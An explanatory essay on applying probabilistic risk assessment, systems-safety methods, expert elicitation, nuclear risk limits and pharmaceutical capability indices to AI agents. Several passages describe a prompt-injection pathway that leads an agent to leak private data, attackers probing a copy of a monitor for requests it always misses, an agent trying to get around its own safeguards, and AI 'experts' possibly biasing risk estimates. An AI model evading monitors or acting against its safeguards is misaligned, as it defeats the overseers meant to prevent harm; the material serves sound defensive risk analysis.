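Engineers can draw a power grid as generators, lines and transformers, then combine the parts' failure rates. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts in this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with the characteristics of the whole system. Its spreadsheet guides assessors from possible hazards to a report card.

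Assessors first choose how detailed the assessment will be and what period it covers, such as one year or five. They then look for hazards in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or writing software
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or computer security
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could harm

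The assessors imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as the example agent finding a way around a restriction, as well as harm from incompetence, such as the agent misreading an address and sending records to the wrong person.

The next step is to trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' illustrations, which would suit the example agent well, a document containing an attacker's prompt injection sits among a system's stored files until an ordinary request retrieves it. The system then sends private data to somebody who shouldn't have it. Assessors can build such pathways forward from the system's abilities, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. More detailed assessments also consider how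 harm could spread, for example when many hospitals use similar models and so make the same mistakes about the same patients.

Assessors then estimate how likely the pathway is, step by step:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Assessors can use test results as evidence about individual steps in a pathway. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about the step at which an attacker must get past the filter. The assessor has to judge how closely the test resembles the pathway and write down the reasoning.

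The resulting probability falls into one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. Harm has six severity levels, the lowest starting at one death or $10 million in damage and the highest at 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Such wide bands avoid false precision, but they can hide large changes. Suppose an accident involving the example agent would cost $10 million. At 0.01 accidents a year, the chance of an accident within a year is just under 1%, and the table gives a risk level of 3. The faulty log raises that chance to 22%, but the risk level rises only to 4. The likelihood scale also has a gap between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so it has no level for a one-in-a-billion risk such as the one in aviation's target.

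The report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of characteristics, along with the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that minor risks wouldn't dilute a serious one in an average. But a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall result as a system with 40. A nuclear assessment would distinguish the two, because it adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences identified. To distinguish them, readers of the AI report card need a second output, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

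Nobody has yet shown that the method gives accurate results. Risk assessment specialists who reviewed it during development liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and they had planned case studies but not yet published any. The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still offered the same version in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but their assessment is not independent because Wisakanto is one of the co-authors.

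A useful first trial would have two teams assess the same AI system without consulting each other. If their report cards differed widely, a company couldn't use the results to compare two systems or to decide whether a new safeguard had helped. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, but argue that written assumptions give people something specific to dispute, unlike an unexplained judgement that a system seems safe. Documenting the assumptions does have that benefit, but it doesn't make the estimates correct.

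### Failures that nobody has listed

Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt this holds for AI systems that work in open-ended settings, because the systems' reasoning is opaque and their mistakes can look like good answers. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may discover new ways to fail. They compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

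An accident missing from the list adds nothing to the total estimated risk, so an incomplete list usually makes a system look safer than it is. The nuclear industry has had this problem too. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami larger than the plant's designers had planned for flooded most of the backup generators. But reactor designs change slowly, so a list that grows with each accident remains useful for decades. AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up such a list.

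Wisakanto and colleagues reply that their categories sample hazards and that no list could be complete. They favour breadth because they think a rough answer about an important risk is better than a precise answer about a minor one. This approach should help assessors catch some hazards they would otherwise overlook. Assessors can't use it to estimate how much risk remains in the hazards they haven't thought of, and Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim they can.

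Nuclear engineers don't need to list every reason a plant might lose its outside power, because the same safeguards have to respond whatever the reason. The example agent's company can likewise start its event tree with "the agent tries to send confidential records outside the company". The agent might do this because of a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or a flaw in its training. The company can block the message without knowing the cause, provided the cause doesn't also weaken the safeguards. This works for a narrow agent when the company can name the few outcomes it most needs to prevent. It helps much less with a general-purpose assistant that gives advice to millions of people, where harm may come from an ordinary-looking answer that no safeguard would recognise.

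### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Event trees and fault trees are used to analyse failures, but a system can also become dangerous while every part does its job. For this reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses neither. It examines how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent that it uses internally, meaning that its staff could no longer check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company might lose control gradually, with no initiating event from which to start an event tree.

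Researchers described a typical AI company from public documents and applied three methods to it. The first, STECA, checks whether a plan for controlling a system leaves anything out. Using it, they found that the published safety frameworks don't name who is responsible for several important tasks, including incident reporting and deciding whether to pause or restrict an agent. The documents give someone the authority to expand an agent's use but don't give anyone the authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but outsiders can't verify that.

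Analysts use STPA, a method that treats safety as a problem of control, to find commands that would be unsafe if people gave them wrongly, too late or not at all. For example, an order to shut down an agent may arrive after the agent has done the damage, even if everybody follows the procedure correctly. An event tree can include this problem once somebody has noticed it. If the example agent's monitor checks actions only after they take effect, it can't stop a harmful message from being sent. Its miss rate for that purpose is 100%, and expected accidents rise from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, even though the monitor works as designed.

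The third method, FRAM, asks how normal variations in people's work could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns:

- Staff relax several controls over time because of the same pressures, such as heavy workloads and too many false alarms.
- The company installs a new model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work.
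- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

The first pattern, called correlated control drift, is close to a common-cause failure. Each change may be reasonable by itself, as when one team removes an alert that has never caught anything and another grants one more exception to the access rules. But the changes all weaken control, and safeguards that once backed each other up start to miss the same problems. If drift doubled the miss rates of both the example agent's monitor and its reviewer, accidents would become four times as frequent, and no fault report would record the change.

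These findings are hypotheses about what could happen. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, and FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, which can differ greatly from official descriptions. The researchers used language models to generate some of the candidate scenarios and treated the set as incomplete. They declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because public information was insufficient to estimate either.

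A developer could use these methods to find problems and an event tree to judge how much each one matters. For drift, the developer would regularly measure how many test cases the monitor misses, how many the reviewer misses, and how many both miss. The event tree would then use current miss rates instead of those from launch. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give auditors similar figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert and how much code each reviewer has to check.

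### Deliberate attack

An event tree needs a frequency for its initiating event, but an attacker can choose how often that event happens. Nuclear regulators therefore treat sabotage separately from accidents. In the United States, the regulator specifies a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must defeat. They may have military training, automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and help from an employee. The operator must plan for such an attack however unlikely it seems, and mock attackers test each plant's defences at least once every three years.

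Wisakanto and colleagues instead include misuse in the same assessment as accidents and ask assessors to estimate its probability. This lets a developer compare the two kinds of risk on one scale, but the estimate can go out of date as soon as more people decide to attack. The safeguards' miss rates can also mislead, because averaging over ordinary tasks would hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit repeatedly. The example agent's monitor misses one harmful action in ten in ordinary use, but an attacker who can practise on a copy of the monitor may find a request that it always misses and keep using it.

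A design-basis threat for the example agent might be an outsider who can place documents in the company's files, knows which monitor the company uses and can make 1,000 attempts. The company would hire testers with those abilities and see whether they succeed. The test wouldn't show whether a stronger attacker would succeed, so somebody would have to decide how strong an attacker to assume. In the nuclear industry the regulator makes that decision, and plant operators can't assume a weaker attacker to save money.

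The agent could also be the attacker. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing methods for measuring cybersecurity risk assume human adversaries with fairly stable abilities. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FRAM, which assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, not to defeat the controls. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an employee who helps the attackers. A developer could treat its agent as that employee and test whether the safeguards hold when the agent tries to get around them. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a more capable agent may defeat safeguards that stopped the last one.

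## Risk estimates and limits set by expert judgement

An event tree needs a probability at every branch. Nuclear engineers can use years of maintenance records to estimate how often a pump fails to start, but in the 1970s they had no such records for core meltdowns. AI developers have no records from which to estimate how likely criminals are to write better malware with an AI model. Risk analysts fill these gaps by asking experts for estimates. To decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable, someone must then set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which nobody may operate or release the system. Experts' knowledge of reactors or software helps them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority to set the threshold.

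### How analysts question experts

If a manager asks a room of engineers for a probability, the most senior person may answer first and the others may adjust their answers to match. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for avoiding this. In the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes such procedures as standard in high-stakes fields and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as an example. A typical exercise has five steps:

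1. Analysts define each quantity precisely and give every expert the same evidence.
2. Each expert, working alone, writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how likely the true value is to lie between them.
3. The experts see one another's answers and reasons, and discuss the differences with a facilitator.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimates.
5. Analysts combine the final answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

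The way analysts combine the experts' estimates can change the result considerably. Suppose three experts estimate that the example agent fails on one task in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 2,700, or 135 failures a year, because the highest estimate dominates. Averaging the logarithms instead gives one in 10,000, or about 36 failures a year. Reporting either number alone would hide that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

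The ranges from step 2 let analysts test the experts. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 100 quantities, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true value. Some analysts therefore include questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. This helps only if skill on those questions carries over to the unknown quantity.

### The Lewis review of 1978

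The nuclear study WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In their review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out that the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record supports only a rate below about one in 100 reactor-years, which is 200 times the study's estimate. Support for the lower figure therefore also had to come from calculation and judgement.

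Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they gave several reasons why its error ranges were too narrow. The study's team had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures properly and used some statistical methods that were wrong. They also carried uncertainties inconsistently from one stage of the calculation to the next. Some of the team's choices probably exaggerated the risk, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during the Browns Ferry fire. Others may have understated it, such as concluding that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing.

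The reviewers did not object to expert judgement itself. They noted that the starting odds in horse races match the results remarkably well over the long run, because the people who set them know racing. Those people also learn within minutes whether they were right. In 1978, experts on core melts had never seen one in a commercial reactor, and experts on AI catastrophes are in a similar position today.

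Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to use the method mainly to compare accidents and decide which deserved attention. They said that where data were scarce, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressured to quantify what they could not. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the limit set by experience.

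The NRC (1979) issued a formal response the following January. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, had also reviewed WASH-1400 and was less critical of its numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study understated the risk by a factor of less than four, if at all, and more likely overstated it. Lewis had allowed for that possibility, and in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* he agreed that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

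Core melts have been about five times as frequent as WASH-1400 estimated. By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted wholly or partly: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because it includes reactor designs the study did not cover, and because a single tsunami led to three of the five melts.

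The NRC continued to rely on expert judgement but made the process more formal. In April 1989 it published a draft of a successor study covering five American plants. The study's experts were trained in estimating probabilities, prepared their own analyses and discussed them with one another. Interviewers then recorded each expert's judgement separately.

### A pilot study of AI and malware

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried using structured elicitation to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of a hypothetical attack on a large American company, in which attackers who have already tricked an employee into giving them access try to develop and install working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that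 the attackers would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles, which had taken those teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts how likely the attackers were to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion. Of the 20 people invited, seven completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting the question.

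On average, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the attackers' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. That range is wide largely because the experts had split into two groups for discussion, and the groups reached different conclusions. Their estimates for the fourth puzzle show how this happened:

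| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The five final answers are therefore more like two independent opinions than five.

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development is messier than a neat, isolated puzzle. Asking more experts would show which opinion is more popular, but not which is correct. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. Such a study could settle much of this disagreement, at least for existing AI models.

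### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI's larger study covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss from each:

loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

They first used crime statistics and past cases to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

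Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the study's nine risk models, which describes ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That model alone required each expert to provide up to 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and to revise them after a workshop. For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

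The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

Such errors matter because the formula multiplies the factors. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the same expert tends to overestimate or underestimate everything, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing all the factors in each simulated calculation from a single expert.

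The simulated experts can be compared with the human experts only on the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the expected loss would fall by a factor of 37. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

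The study mainly found that the AI available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models. Expected losses fell in the other two. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would hinder some attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

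### What could confirm an estimate

Nobody has yet checked either SaferAI study against actual attacks. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the larger study's simulated values for implausible ones, but that can't show whether the plausible ones are right. A comparison with actual attacks would be difficult because victims often conceal attacks, attackers rarely publicise their failures, and incident records seldom show whether AI was used. The models also do not account for the changes defenders make to their methods.

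Jackson and colleagues report on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed problems of this kind. Murray is a co-author, so the report is partly SaferAI's assessment of its own approach, though a candid one. Jackson and colleagues write that AI risk modelling has no equivalent of the flood records insurers use to check their models, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

The participants disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their time is expensive. Some participants suggested generalist forecasters with good track records, while others doubted that their skill extends to highly technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but using them means relying on an AI model to estimate the danger from models like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might bias their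 answers, which would be hard to detect without outcomes to check the answers against.

The participants also doubted that more detailed risk models would be more accurate. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. Many participants preferred to build several simpler models and compare them. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual losses but still show that the same safeguard would reduce losses most. Lewis and colleagues recommended a similar use for WASH-1400, and it is also the best use of the SaferAI models.

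Applying a threshold requires an estimate of total risk, not just a ranking. Risk models leave out some accidents, so their totals may be too low. They can therefore show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Uplift studies could at least check the estimates for individual steps, such as the probability that a novice with an AI model writes working malware.

### Nuclear limits and the unit of risk

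The NRC's benchmark for core damage is about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors that just met it would average one such accident a century. The benchmark stands in for the NRC's broader goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' other risks of death. The NRC uses the benchmark along with its design rules, and a plant that exceeds it does not automatically have to close.

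Britain's nuclear regulator uses two levels for the risk that an accident will kill a person living near a nuclear site. It does not normally accept a risk above one in 10,000 a year, and it seeks no further reductions below one in a million a year. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

An AI limit could apply per task, per year of operation or per model. Suppose that a developer sells 10,000 copies of the example agent, each doing 365,000 tasks a year, and replaces the underlying model every month. A limit of one serious accident in 10,000 would then permit very different amounts of harm:

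| One serious accident in 10,000 | Accidents permitted per year |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 365,000 |
| Agent-years (one copy running for a year) | 1 |
| Models, counting all copies for as long as they are in use | 0.0012 |

With a limit per task, engineers know how reliable the agent must be, but the permitted harm rises as more people use the agent. A limit per agent-year, the closest equivalent of a reactor-year, has the same problem. A limit per model covers all copies of that model, but the permitted harm rises if the developer releases models more often. For severe harm, the best limit is probably one per calendar year for everything the developer operates, because the public bears the total risk.

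Even a yearly limit must include a limit on the size of an accident. One accident a year among the 10,000 agents gives the same long-run average number of failures as a flaw that makes all of them fail together once in 10,000 years. Society may reasonably fear the simultaneous failure more. Copies of one model are also more likely to fail together than reactors at separate sites.

Testing alone could not confirm a strict yearly limit, just as it cannot confirm aviation's target. If all 10,000 agents together are allowed one serious accident a century, the risk per task can be no more than one in 365 billion, and supporting that figure through testing would take over a trillion tasks without an accident. The developer would have to rely on safeguards and on expert estimates of how often those safeguards fail.

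### Who should set the limits

Most AI developers' published policies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. A model that crosses one triggers extra safeguards or a pause. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues described these thresholds as largely qualitative. Two assessors could disagree, for example, about whether a model provides "meaningful uplift". California's law on frontier AI is more specific about severity, since it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability.

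Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit the harm people care about. Their main reservation is that risk estimates are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

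This gives companies something they can test, but the capability threshold still depends on the unreliable estimate. Suppose a regulator decided that AI must not raise the malware group's chance of success above 50%. Using Group A's average estimate of 58% from SaferAI's pilot, the regulator would prohibit a model that solves the fourth puzzle, but using Group B's estimate of 33%, it would allow the same model. A cautious regulator could use the higher estimate, but it would then restrict a model that may do little harm.

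Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies and AI safety organisations setting risk tolerances. They argue that society should decide through democratic deliberation how much harm to human life it accepts. In their view, these organisations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards, especially for military AI. They want AI in safety-critical and defence systems to meet the thresholds that already apply to such systems.

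Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds, so the disagreement is mostly about what companies should do until regulators act. Khlaaf and West are right about uses that already have a limit. A company that puts an AI model in an aircraft's flight controls should not be able to choose a looser limit than the aviation regulator's. A general-purpose assistant has no such limit, so a figure published by its developer at least gives regulators and the public something specific to challenge. But the developer profits from a loose limit, so permission to release the model should not depend on the developer's own figure.

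## Measuring variation with pharmaceutical capability indices

Drug manufacturers can weigh tablets and measure what is in them, so they rarely have to ask experts how often their products fail. No two tablets are exactly alike, and the manufacturer has to show that the differences are small enough to be harmless and will stay that way. Because an AI agent's work also varies from one task to the next, some researchers have borrowed the capability index, the statistic manufacturers use to compare variation with acceptable limits.

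### The three stages of process validation

Many tests of a tablet destroy it, so a manufacturer can't test every tablet it sells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires manufacturers to validate the process that makes the tablets. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines this as collecting and evaluating data, from design through commercial production, to establish that the process can consistently deliver a good product. The work has three stages:

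1. **Process design.** The manufacturer uses development work and trials to learn which materials, settings and conditions affect the product, then decides how to control them.
2. **Process qualification.** The manufacturer checks the building and equipment, then makes batches at commercial scale to find out whether the process gives the same result each time.
3. **Continued process verification.** During routine production, the manufacturer keeps collecting data to check that the process stays under control as materials, equipment and staff change.

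Before 2011, many companies treated validation as making three good batches in a row. Yang, in *Process Validation*, points out that three successes don't establish how likely future batches are to pass. They are weak evidence because, by the calculation behind the rule of three, a process that spoils 63% of its batches still has a 5% chance of producing three good ones. Under the 2011 guidance, which specifies no number of batches, manufacturers should understand where variation comes from, detect it, work out its effects, and control it in proportion to the risk.

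A manufacturer needs to study variation even when its batches meet every specification. *Statistics and Process Validation* describes a company that accepted its qualification batches when they met all specifications. The FDA objected that the company had not examined variation within each batch. Two of the four batches had also produced results outside the specifications, yet the company's report recommended reducing some of the tests.

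The FDA does not set a minimum value for any capability index. Each manufacturer must judge whether it understands its process well enough to sell the product. The agency's validation guidance recommends that a statistician, or someone with similar training, develop the procedures for evaluating stability and capability, as Fierce Pharma's *Statistics star in validation guidance update* noted. An AI developer therefore can't take a minimum value from the FDA and would have to justify its own.

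### How Cpk works

The most common capability index is Cpk. It is the distance from a process's average to its nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations:

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, and μ is the average. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far individual results typically fall from the average.

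A tablet might have a target of 100 mg of a drug and acceptable limits of 95 and 105 mg. Suppose the tablets average 101 mg, with a standard deviation of 1 mg. The upper limit is 4 mg from the average and the lower limit is 6 mg away. Cpk is the distance to the nearer limit divided by three standard deviations, which here is 4/3, or 1.33. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, about 32 tablets in a million will contain too much. With a Cpk of 1.0, about 1,350 in a million would fall beyond the nearer limit.

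These predictions hold only while the process is stable, even if the original measurements were accurate. If the tablets average 100 mg while the manufacturer takes its measurements, Cpk is 1.67 and fewer than one tablet in a million is defective. If a new supplier's powder then raises the average to 103 mg, Cpk falls to 0.67 and about 2.3% of tablets contain too much.

BioProcess International's *A Statistical Approach to Assess and Justify Potential Product Specifications* states that Cpk is valid only if the process is stable and the analyst knows what kind of distribution the measurements follow. Both conditions are hard to establish from limited data. When analysts can't assume stability, they can use a related index, Ppk. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, explains that Cpk uses short-term variation, estimated from the differences between consecutive results, while Ppk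 uses the spread of all the results over a longer period. Ppk therefore includes past shifts in the average but can't predict new ones.

Large drug companies don't all use the same index. ISPE's *How Robust Is Your Process Capability Program?* reports a survey of only 15 respondents, from 11 companies, in which 53% used Cpk, 27% used Ppk and 20% used both.

### A capability index for AI systems

An international standard called ISO/IEC 25059 describes the qualities a good AI system should have. One is functional correctness, meaning that the system gives the right results, but the standard doesn't specify how to measure it. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a method based on Cpk. Their concern is that a single average, such as 83% accuracy, can create false confidence, because a different test sample would have given a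 different figure. The method has four steps:

1. Agree on a specification limit with the people who need the system. For example, "must not miss many frauds" could become "must catch at least 95% of frauds".
2. Choose test cases that reflect real use. Experts divide the cases into groups, such as regions or types of transaction, and estimate how common each group is. Testers then pick cases at random from each group.
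3. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the test results, allowing some cases to appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the success rate. It does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates gives a 95% confidence interval.
4. Calculate the index by comparing the average's distance from the specification limit with its distance from the end of the confidence interval.

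For a system with a lower limit, the last step is:

index = (average − LSL) / (average − lower end of the confidence interval)

Albertini and colleagues consider a system unacceptable if its index is below 1. At 1, it may be suitable for non-critical uses with careful monitoring, and above 2 it is excellent.

They applied the method to two systems that companies already use. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from camera images. An expert set an acceptable range for each image, and the system's estimate had to fall within it for at least 70% of images. The other detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

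| | Cargo deck system | Fraud detection system |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 35 of 42 images correct | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds caught |
| Specification limit | 70% | 98% |
| Average after bootstrapping | 83.4% | 99.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.6% to 99.7% |
| Index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The cargo deck accuracy of 83% is above the 70% limit, but it is based on only 42 images, so the confidence interval almost reaches the limit. The errors occurred on images with shadows, fog or containers the same colour as the deck, so a foggier month could lower the accuracy. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider using the system but should keep monitoring it.

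A test on 9,033 frauds should give an index of about 5.6 and a much narrower interval than the one reported, which fits a sample of about 1,100 frauds. Albertini and colleagues may have resampled a smaller set, but they don't say so.

### What practitioners thought of the method

Albertini and colleagues presented the results to four AI practitioners, two of whom had worked on the systems, and interviewed each one. All four at least partly agreed that every step was suitable, and strongly agreed about bootstrapping. They also said they would use or recommend the method. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the group was very small and the researchers had just presented their own proposal, which they acknowledge may have encouraged agreement.

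One practitioner doubted that anybody could define a specification limit for very abstract problems. Another said that a sample reflecting real use might contain too few frauds, because fraud is rare and its methods keep changing. A third thought that the index works only if one measurement captures everything the business cares about. Albertini and colleagues replied that a company can calculate several indices and focus mainly on the lowest.

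One practitioner also asked what the index adds when a system is clearly far above or below its limit. Albertini and colleagues answered that a standard number makes decisions depend less on an engineer's feelings about a result. This would be a benefit if a given index value always meant the same thing.

### How sample size changes the index

The example agent shows why it doesn't. Suppose that the agent completes 96% of its tasks correctly and that the company requires at least 93%. This is a looser test than staying within its permissions, since most incorrect work is harmless. If the company groups tasks into batches and calculates the success rate of each, the rates will vary by chance even if the agent never changes. For batches of n tasks, the standard deviation is:

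σ = √(0.96 × 0.04 / n)

With 400 tasks in a batch, σ is 0.98 percentage points, and Cpk is 3 / (3 × 0.98), or about 1.0. With 1,600 tasks, σ is half as large and Cpk is about 2.0. The index proposed by Albertini and colleagues depends on sample size in the same way, because the distance from the average to the end of a 95% confidence interval is about two standard deviations of the sample's success rate:

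| Tasks in each batch or test | Cpk of batch success rates | Albertini and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The agent performs equally well in every row, but it scores as unacceptable on the study's index after 100 tasks and excellent after 1,600. Likewise, if the cargo deck system had been tested on 168 images and got the same share right, its index would have roughly doubled to more than 2.

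Tablets don't have this problem, because measuring more of them gives a more accurate estimate of σ without making the tablets more alike. A confidence interval, by contrast, measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the sample grows. The cargo deck system's low index mostly reflects the small number of images, though Albertini and colleagues interpret it as a sign of the model's instability.

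The index is still a valid test of whether the average meets the limit, because a value above 1 means the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side. But a larger value doesn't necessarily mean a better system. An agent that succeeds on 93.1% of tasks, barely above its limit, would be rated "excellent" after about a million tasks. A company would learn more from the success rate, its confidence interval and the number of tasks tested.

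Cpk can be more useful if the company always defines a batch the same way, such as one day's work. For the example agent's 1,000 daily tasks, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points and a Cpk of 1.6. If the daily rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, Cpk is only 0.5, and something other than chance is making some days worse. If a misleading document caused 100 failures in one day, the problem would be easy to see because that day's success rate would fall by about 10 points. This is closer to how drug manufacturers look for variation within and between batches.

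### Unreliable decisions near a threshold

Manufacturers often approve a process if its measured Cpk is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied how often this rule gives the wrong answer. If the true Cpk is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows, because the estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. Larger samples help only when the true value differs from the threshold. With 32 measurements, a common number in engineering audits, a process whose true Cpk is within 0.05 of the threshold is wrongly approved or rejected more than 30% of the time.

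To see how often this matters, Jiang and Yang examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the decision changed. Most decisions were very stable, but for about 8% of the dimensions the less common decision came up more than 20% of the time. The problem is therefore limited to processes near the threshold. Fewer than 5% of the 880 dimensions had a measured Cpk within 0.1 of the 1.33 threshold, compared with about 30% in a second set of 500.

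Jiang and Yang used that second set in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026), which examines how errors in Cpk affect the predicted number of defects. With 32 measurements, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. For one dimension with a Cpk of 1.33, an error of that size changed the predicted defect rate from 33 per million to either 2 or 211.

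Assuming the wrong distribution can cause a much larger error. Another dimension had a Cpk of 1.89 when a normal distribution was assumed, which implies about one defect in 93 million. A distribution that fitted the measurements better implies about one in 3,400. The RoMA method for testing AI systems has a similar weakness.

Their proposed remedy, in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), is to raise the threshold by a margin that depends on the uncertainty:

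required Cpk = C₀ + k × SE

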